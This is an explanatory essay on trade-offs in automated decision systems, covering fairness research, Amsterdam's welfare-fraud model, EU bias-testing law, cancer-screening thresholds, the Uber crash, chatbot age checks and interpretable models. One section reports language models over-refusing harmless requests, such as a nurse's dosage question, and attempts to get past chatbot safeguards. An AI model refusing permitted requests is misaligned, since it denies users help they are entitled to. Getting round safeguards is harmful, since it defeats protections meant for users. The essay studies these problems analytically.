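Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani (2021) found a much smaller loss of accuracy in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied real problems in which an agency could help or inspect only a limited number of cases, such as mental health outreach to people who had been in jail, housing inspections and support for students at risk of dropping out. They set separate thresholds so that the model reached the same share of true cases in each group, then tested them on later data. The share of selected cases that were correct barely changed.

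Suppose a programme has 500 places and fairness requires moving 20 of them from people with a 41% risk to people with a 39% risk. On average, the programme would reach 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 fewer true cases. If it had to move 200 places from people with a 60% risk to people with a 20% risk, it would reach an average of 80 fewer. The loss depends on how many places must move and how steeply risk falls around the cutoff.

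The two studies also tested different kinds of equality, so neither refutes the other. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised missed cases and had no reason to expect the same result for false alarms. When an organisation measures how much accuracy it loses by making its own model fairer, "accuracy" means agreement with the records. If the records are biased, a fairer model may score worse because it no longer reproduces the mistakes in them.

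Some unfairness can be removed without reducing accuracy. Two models can each be wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants, but one may make 70 of its errors in a single group while the other splits them evenly. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, John Logan Koepke and colleagues argue that companies should have a duty to look for such alternatives because they so often exist. But a search through hundreds of models will turn up some that look fair on the test data by chance. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas concluded in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025) that no purely numerical definition is enough and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness.

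US employment law already recognizes this argument. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, workers can challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever the employer's intentions. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it does, it loses if it refuses to adopt an effective, less discriminatory alternative that the workers have identified.

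The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this kind of rule. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to claims based on disparate impact, and the planned withdrawal of the federal hiring guidelines follows the same policy. But agencies can't repeal Title VII, and workers can still sue. States also act under their own laws. In July 2025 the lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over claims that, among other things, it failed to test its lending models for disparate impact.

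An employer now risks private and state claims if it doesn't look for an alternative, but if it openly chooses a model for its racial results, it risks a federal complaint that it made a race-conscious decision. The safest alternative is one that the employer can also justify on other grounds, for example because it drops an input that had little to do with the job.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

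Few organisations have tried as hard as Amsterdam to make a model fair, or disclosed as much about the result. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains the full joint investigation by MIT Technology Review and two partners. One of those partners, Lighthouse Reports, explains the data and tests in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

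Amsterdam began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. That year it emerged that a national system had helped to wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of welfare applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, be right more often about those it investigated, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since recipients have to repay anything they were not entitled to. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

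Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score, and flagged anyone above 0.56. Its designers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged case really deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided the application.

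The training data were weaker than the design. They came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will overestimate risk. If 7% of new applicants needed investigation and half of the training cases did, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of only about 9%.

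The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. The first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much depended on that choice:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
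| False alarms: share of those with nothing to investigate who are flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. This measure is weak when base rates differ. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were labelled investigation-worthy. If the city had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, the result would have been perfectly fair by its measure. But a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 35% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one.

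In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications. By its chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

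To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data by nationality. Cases that merited investigation counted more if the person had a Western nationality and less if they did not. For other cases, the weighting was reversed. The difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew substantially, as did the disadvantage for full-time parents, whom the model already flagged wrongly more often than other people. The difference between men and women remained.

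When base rates differ, a model cannot achieve equality between groups on every measure, but one that predicts better can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it calls such trade-offs between measures mathematically guaranteed. Reweighting adds no information about anyone, so in Amsterdam improving one measure was likely to worsen another.

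The city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Applicants with children fared worse too, a difference the city had not looked for.

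The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. If caseworkers flag 100 people and 55 flags are wrong, while a model flags 150 and 80 are wrong, the model wrongly flags more people, but a smaller share of its flags is wrong. The platform doesn't give the figures needed to resolve the disagreement.

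"Inconclusive" is a plausible description of the bias results. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly one time in five. The sources disagree about whether the city still had a baseline. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, which made a comparison impossible. Without a baseline, the city couldn't tell whether the model or the mix of applicants had changed.

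The score threshold was probably too low, which would explain the extra flags and be easy to fix. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

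Groot Wassink in effect treated non-discrimination as a limit the model had to be shown to meet, a reasonable rule when a wrong flag can delay someone's income. But stopping the model is also a risk response, and it returned applicants to a process the city had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

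Other critics would not have accepted a better model either. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the project, arguing that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other inputs, but went ahead. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. He also doubted that the city should judge people by their past behaviour at all, and suggested instead building a model to find people who miss out on benefits.

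Neither a bias test nor a complaints procedure can resolve objections of this kind. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in welfare AI only slightly. Amsterdam consulted the people affected two years after design began, and told its elected council only in the month planned for the launch. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, said that by then politicians were "being informed" rather than asked. If the city had first decided whether it wanted to profile applicants at all, it might have saved the money or built a different system.

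### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

Amsterdam left nationality and sex out of its model but needed both to discover that the model was biased. Any organisation that tests for fairness has the same problem, because it can't compare error rates between groups without knowing who belongs to each one.

Guessing people's groups, for instance from surnames and addresses, is a poor substitute for knowing them. Suppose two groups are equally large, the guesses are wrong for 20% of people in each, and those mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors. People labelled as group A are then 80% A and 20% B, and the reverse is true for group B. A true difference of 10 percentage points in false alarm rates will appear as a difference of 6, so a model that exceeds its limit could pass.

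But collecting the data also creates risks. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* gives the arguments against allowing it: stored records of ethnicity or health threaten privacy and can leak, organisations might use the permission as a pretext, and having the data doesn't guarantee that anyone can remove the bias. The argument in favour is that discrimination otherwise goes undetected.

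The GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex, age and nationality are not among them, which made Amsterdam's tests easier. The hospital's diagnosis of a blood disorder is health data, so reusing it to test the sepsis model for bias needs a legal basis.

The EU AI Act originally gave such permission only to companies that supply high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to suppliers and users of other AI. Both a hospital that buys its sepsis model and the company that built the model can now rely on the article. For this wider group, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful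 discrimination.

All of them may process such data only "exceptionally" and to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The European Commission had proposed a looser test, but Cooley reports that lawmakers restored strict necessity. An organisation also has to meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures restrict reuse of the data and protect it to a current standard, for example by replacing names with codes.
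3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

Strict necessity should limit how much data an organisation collects, as well as whether it collects any. To compare missed sepsis cases by ethnicity, the hospital needs the ethnicity of patients who had sepsis, not of all its patients. If totals by group are already available, it may not need individual records.

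Article 4a permits testing but doesn't require the wider group to do any, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have a separate duty to look for bias once the postponed rules apply. According to the recitals to the amendment, these suppliers should be able to use the permission before then to prepare.

The deletion rule is awkward because a bias correction can seem to work and later fail. Amsterdam's reweighted model passed its test and then showed a different bias on new applicants. A team that deletes its group data after the first success will have to collect more for the next test and justify the collection again. The team should therefore set a retention period that covers the pilot and wait for live results before declaring the bias corrected.

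The ban on sharing makes outside checks harder. If an auditor cannot copy the records, the organisation can run the auditor's tests itself and hand over the totals. Amsterdam did this for the journalists because data protection law prevented it from releasing individual records. This let them find the bias against parents, which the city had missed. But they had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it repeated parts of its analysis for them.

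## When safety measures cost usefulness or privacy

With a higher threshold, Amsterdam's welfare model would have sent fewer innocent people to an investigator, but it would also have missed more applications that needed investigating. Any system that turns a score into a yes or a no has this tradeoff. It is hardest in safety systems, where a cautious setting protects some people by inconveniencing others.

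### Moving the threshold

Breast screening shows how the trade works. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) reports how an AI system scored 13,896 past mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1 to 10, with 10 the most suspicious. Of these, 1,254 belonged to women with breast cancer, including some whose cancer came to light only after screening. The published counts allow anyone to work out what different thresholds would have done:

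| Scores flagged | Missed cancers | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra cancer caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 252 (20%) | 1,153 (9%) | |
| 9 and 10 | 169 (13%) | 2,308 (18%) | 14 |
| 8 to 10 | 135 (11%) | 3,381 (27%) | 32 |
| 6 to 10 | 89 (7%) | 5,256 (42%) | 41 |

Each step down in the threshold catches more cancers, but the number of extra false alarms for each extra cancer rises. That number would be much higher in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose a sample in which about one mammogram in 11 came from a woman with cancer. If the true figure were eight in 1,000, lowering the threshold from 10 to 9 would cause about 170 extra false alarms for each extra cancer caught.

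Changing the threshold doesn't make the system better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. To find out which of two systems is better, a team has to compare them at the same false alarm rate. The Norwegian researchers compared the AI system with the first of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. When they set the system's threshold to match the radiologist's false alarm rate of 2.4%, the system caught 68.3% of the cancers and the radiologist caught 68.6%, so neither was clearly better.

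### The Swedish mammography trial

Radiologists can screen mammograms better with AI than without it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

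Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. A lower threshold could not have produced this result, because it would have increased the false alarm rate as well.

The trial's main purpose was to check for harm. Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. They had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower (1.55 per 1,000 women with AI against 1.76 without), with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI narrowly passed the non-inferiority test, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

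The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other 65 may be due to chance, and some would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused symptoms, and a woman treated for such a cancer has been harmed by the screening even though her case isn't counted as a false alarm. Reassuringly, detection improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. Longer follow-up would help show how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

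When a system improves, the people running it can also choose how to use the improvement. Sweden's programme found more cancers, kept false alarms steady and, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Denmark's programme used part of the improvement to reduce false alarms, from 2.39% to 1.63%, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens. The Danish figures compare two periods rather than randomised groups, so other changes may have contributed.

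### A delay that held back braking

In 2018 Uber was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and was concerned that they would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. To deal with these false alarms, it had the system hold back the brakes for one second when avoiding a collision required braking beyond set limits. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

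On the evening of 18 March, one of the cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
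| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the wheel |

The system had another fault besides the delay. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. By the time it recognised an emergency, braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision, but could still have made the impact less severe. The car had about 22 metres left, and braking at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared over that distance would have cut its speed to about 18 mph. The actual impact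 speed would have been higher, since brakes take time to build up force. But even without the delay, the system would not have braked fully, because its designers had reserved hard braking for collisions it could avoid altogether.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at her phone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. The delay relied on an attentive person to brake when the system did not, but Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one a few months earlier and had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Someone who checked only the delay might have approved it, assuming the operator was a sufficient backup. Checking all three changes together would have shown that one distracted person could leave the car with no emergency braking.

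Uber later shortened the delay in stages, tested the effect and then removed the delay. It also changed the software to remember an object's earlier positions. In a simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show whether false alarms would increase at 45 mph.

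### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is a false alarm in which a language model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to tell a nurse which dose of a painkiller is dangerous. Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that sound alarming and reporting the share it refuses.

Justin Cui and colleagues tested 32 models in *OR-Bench* (2024) and found that those that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too, with a correlation of nearly 0.9. This pattern would appear if most developers were choosing different refusal thresholds rather than building better filters. In an extreme case, the SAGE prompt made one small model refuse every harmless request in the 2026 tests by Si and colleagues.

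These tests contain unusually confusing requests, so they overstate how often ordinary users are refused. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic measured refusals in real traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They added separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The success rate of attempts to get around its safeguards fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and the system used about 24% more computing power. Like the Swedish radiologists, Anthropic had improved the system rather than just changing the threshold, though the increase in refusals still amounts to 3,800 per million requests.

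A refusal can make a model less useful even when the model has interpreted the request correctly. At its launch in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would review code for security flaws and repair them, but would not write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real. Defenders use these programs to decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers can use them to break in, and no filter can separate the two uses if the requests are identical.

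OpenAI responded by planning less restrictive safeguards for defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Setting a different threshold for each kind of user avoids refusing everyone, but the provider then has to find out who its users are. Users therefore give up some privacy in exchange for a more useful system.

### Guessing and abstaining

A model can also decline because it doesn't have the answer. Abstaining prevents false statements, which matter most when a user can't easily check them. But a model that abstains whenever it is slightly unsure will withhold many correct answers.

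The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models 3,000 factual questions, which they answer without tools such as web search, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its page for the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines a "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer.

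In autumn 2026 the rate varied widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the same firm, reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting.

The rate has a weakness, which is that it leaves out how much a model knows. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, the published figures imply roughly these results for every 100 questions:

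| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher guessing rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because there are fewer questions it can't answer. Someone who picked a model by guessing rate alone would choose Argon, which gives only two wrong answers but fully answers only half the questions.

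The best model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable comes first with 79 − 12 = 67 points. If it does five times as much harm, Fable scores 79 − (5 × 12) = 19, Carbon about 35 and Argon about 38. A quiz app might reasonably choose Fable, and a hospital that wants drug information might choose Argon, provided its staff can look elsewhere when the model abstains.

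The same reasoning gives a rule for a single question. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right, and let a wrong answer do c times as much harm as a right one does good. Answering is worthwhile on average if p is greater than c × (1 − p), which means

p > c/(1 + c).

Let c be the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If c is 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If c is 5, the threshold rises to about 83%. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. Abstaining on all of them would prevent about 40 wrong answers and lose about 60 right ones, which is worthwhile if c is 5 but not if c is 1. The rule also requires the model's confidence to be calibrated. If c is 5, a model that is right only 60% of the time when it estimates 90% will answer questions it should decline.

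If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, c is 0 and guessing always raises the expected score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that most benchmarks work this way and so reinforce overconfidence during training. Their own test deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, which suits some uses better than others. On an earlier version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon gave 13 fewer right answers per 100 questions than GPT-6 Astra and about 11 fewer wrong ones. Their net scores are therefore almost equal, at 42 and 43 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), though a user would find the two models very different.

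Comparisons between models can't show exactly how much abstaining reduces usefulness, because the models have also learned different facts. Carbon guesses more than Argon but also gets ten more questions in every 100 right. A cleaner experiment would run the same model each time and vary only the instruction about when to abstain. Less guessing also doesn't have to mean fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that its guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous leading model, while its accuracy was slightly higher. An organisation can also let the model look up facts it hasn't learned, which the test forbids.

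### Age checks

Chatbot companies that want to protect children first have to find out which users are children, and this reduces adults' privacy somewhat. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), was unusually direct about the conflict. The statement appeared on 16 September 2025, the day parents told a US Senate hearing about children who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

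Altman set out three principles. The first is that conversations with AI deserve the kind of protection the law gives to conversations with a doctor, although OpenAI would scan for serious misuse and might refer the worst cases to human reviewers. The second is that adults should be free to use the system as they like within broad limits. The third is that teenagers need protection, and their safety ranks above their privacy and freedom. OpenAI later repeated this ranking in a teen safety blueprint for Japan.

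The ranking means different rules for adults and teenagers. An adult can get help with a short story that depicts a suicide, but a teenager can't. If a teenager expresses suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and if it couldn't reach them and harm seemed imminent, it would contact the authorities. A system would estimate each user's age from how they use ChatGPT, and anyone whose age was in doubt would get the under-18 version. Some people might have to show identification. Altman called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

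Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, describes parental controls, announced at the end of September 2025, that let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and adjust the settings. In January 2026 OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT. Adults whom the system wrongly treats as minors can regain full access by proving their age to an outside company, Persona, for instance with a selfie.

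How much privacy this costs depends on the error rates. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors, and its test catches 95% of minors and wrongly flags 10% of adults:

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 810 |

The service sends 90 adults to an identity check to protect 95 minors. Almost half the people it flags are adults because it has nine adult users for every minor, even though the test classifies about 90% of adults correctly. If only 20 of the 1,000 users were minors, the same test would flag 98 adults and 19 minors.

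Treating every doubtful case as a minor means choosing a low threshold. Suppose an even lower threshold caught 99 of the 100 minors but flagged 25% of the adults. It would protect four more minors and send 135 more adults to the check, or about 34 for each extra minor. Ranking safety first for teenagers doesn't settle whether this is acceptable, because most of the burden falls on adults. A company could settle it by publishing a limit for each error rate.

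The table also leaves out some drawbacks. Estimating age from behaviour requires analysing how all 1,000 people use the service, including the 810 adults the system never flags. Catching a minor does not guarantee their protection, since a determined teenager can borrow an older person's document or move to a service without checks.

Storing identity documents creates another risk, because they can be stolen and people can't change their face or date of birth as they would a password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an attacker had broken into a company that handled its customer support. The attacker may have obtained images of government identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age.

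Deleting documents quickly reduces this risk more than almost anything else. Suppose a service with 100 million users has the proportions in the table, so that 9 million adults a year submit a document, and each year there is a 1% chance of a theft that takes every document on file. If the service keeps each document for a year, an average of 90,000 people a year will be exposed. If it deletes each one after a week, it will have about 173,000 on file at any time, and the average falls to roughly 1,700. It is better still if the company that checks the document keeps no copy and reports only that the user is over 18.

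Even if age-check data is deleted, digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the checks shut out adults who have no suitable document. They also object that the checks discourage other adults from asking about sexuality, illness or abuse, because they can no longer be sure of staying anonymous. Contacting parents may save a teenager whose family would otherwise not know of the danger, but it may endanger one whose distress comes from violence at home. Other teenagers may stop confiding in the chatbot if they expect it to tell their parents.

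Parents who have lost a child make the opposite complaint, that a company should not release a product to teenagers and add the protection later. In the example, five minors in every 100 still get the adult version. A safer default for everyone would protect those five without identifying anybody, whereas the usual reply, lowering the threshold again, would require another 135 identity checks. If the adult version also responded to signs of suicidal intent by stopping role-play and offering help, a wrong guess about age would matter less. Adults, including the writer with a story about suicide, would lose some freedom, and OpenAI would have to decide whether that loss is smaller than the loss of privacy from the extra checks.

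## When explanation and disclosure conflict with accuracy, privacy or security

An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as a minor may want to know which habits led to the mistake. A full answer would help them contest the decision, but it would also show teenagers how to pass as adults. Requiring an explanation can also reduce accuracy, if the most accurate model is too complicated for anyone to understand.

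### Readable models and added explanations

A person can follow a readable model from the inputs to the result. A simple credit scorecard, for example, awards points for payment history and card use, and the bank lends to anyone who reaches the pass mark. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) presents a way to build scorecards that people can add up by hand, and states that "the explanation is the model itself".

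An opaque model may combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numbers, so a team needs a separate tool to explain the model's predictions. SHAP, a widely used tool, divides a prediction among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified".

| Reader | Readable model | Explanation added to an opaque model |
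|---|---|---|
| User, such as a loan officer | Can see which facts the model ignores and allow for them | Gets a short list of factors, which may be wrong in this case |
| Auditor | Can check every rule | Gets clues about what to test, and has to test the explanation too |
| Person refused a loan | Can see where points were lost and spot wrong data | Gets a reason, but can't tell whether it is the real one |

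In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explanations added to black box models are too unreliable for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so any added explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. An explanation can also match the model's results using different variables. In US data, age and criminal record are correlated with race, so an explanation tool could attribute a prediction of rearrest to race even if the model never used race.

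Added explanations can still expose serious faults. One neural network that read X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Rudin accepts that an added explanation would have revealed this.

Even an exact explanation of a credit refusal depends on what the applicant is compared with. Suppose a scorecard awards up to 50 points for payment history and 40 for card use, and an applicant gets 20 and 15. Compared with a perfect record, the applicant lost 30 points on payment history and 25 on card use, so payment history is the main reason for the refusal. But if successful applicants average 35 and 38, the applicant is 15 points behind them on payment history and 23 behind on card use, so card use is the main reason.

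Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in a simulation with an opaque model. One applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available credit. Late payments were the main reason for refusal when the applicant was compared with a broad group who had narrowly passed, but credit use was the main reason when the applicant was compared with people who had passed despite more similar payment histories. US Regulation B, which covers the reasons lenders give, recognises more than one comparison. A lender should therefore choose its comparison in advance, so that it cannot pick whichever reason is least awkward.

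### Are readable models less accurate?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. The argument concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful in themselves, such as age or income. Rudin writes that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on properly prepared data of this kind. Readability can also improve accuracy, because people who understand a model notice errors in its data. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, while correcting and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

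Rudin's best-known example compares COMPAS, a program that scores defendants, with a model that has only three rules. The three-rule model predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Broward County data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. People can also easily see that the three-rule model treats men and women differently, so they can object.

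However, COMPAS is opaque mainly because its maker keeps it secret. Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if published, so the comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Recent benchmarks test complexity more directly. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, report accuracy on four collections of classification tasks, 386 in all:

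| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a weighted sum | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| Explainable boosting machine, a sum of curves | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| CatBoost, opaque decision trees | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TabICLv2, an opaque model pre-trained for tables | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |

The explainable boosting machine comes within two points of CatBoost in every test, which supports Rudin's argument. But TabICLv2, a type of model that did not exist when Rudin wrote, beats the explainable boosting machine by 1.4 to 5.1 points. The tests don't cover Rudin's full argument because they used at most 1,600 training rows and left out the repeated data cleaning that Rudin considers essential.

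The explainable boosting machine is also hard to read. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) counts the parts a reviewer would have to inspect. Across 24 real datasets, the machine averaged 2,278 parts, and LightGBM, an opaque tree model, averaged 3,051. Models with about 140 parts scored roughly one point lower on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, which was around 90% here. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the curves in such models are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge. Koike's simpler version, with 15 smooth components, lost less than one point of AUC in predicting diabetes, but its typical error in predicting bicycle rentals was a third larger.

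The loss of accuracy also depends on which readable model a team tries. In one comparison in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 62 points below an opaque tree model on a 100-point scale, while a single decision tree scored four points below. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so a team has to try several. The sparsest models also took significantly longer to train. Rudin replies that when the stakes are high, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model.

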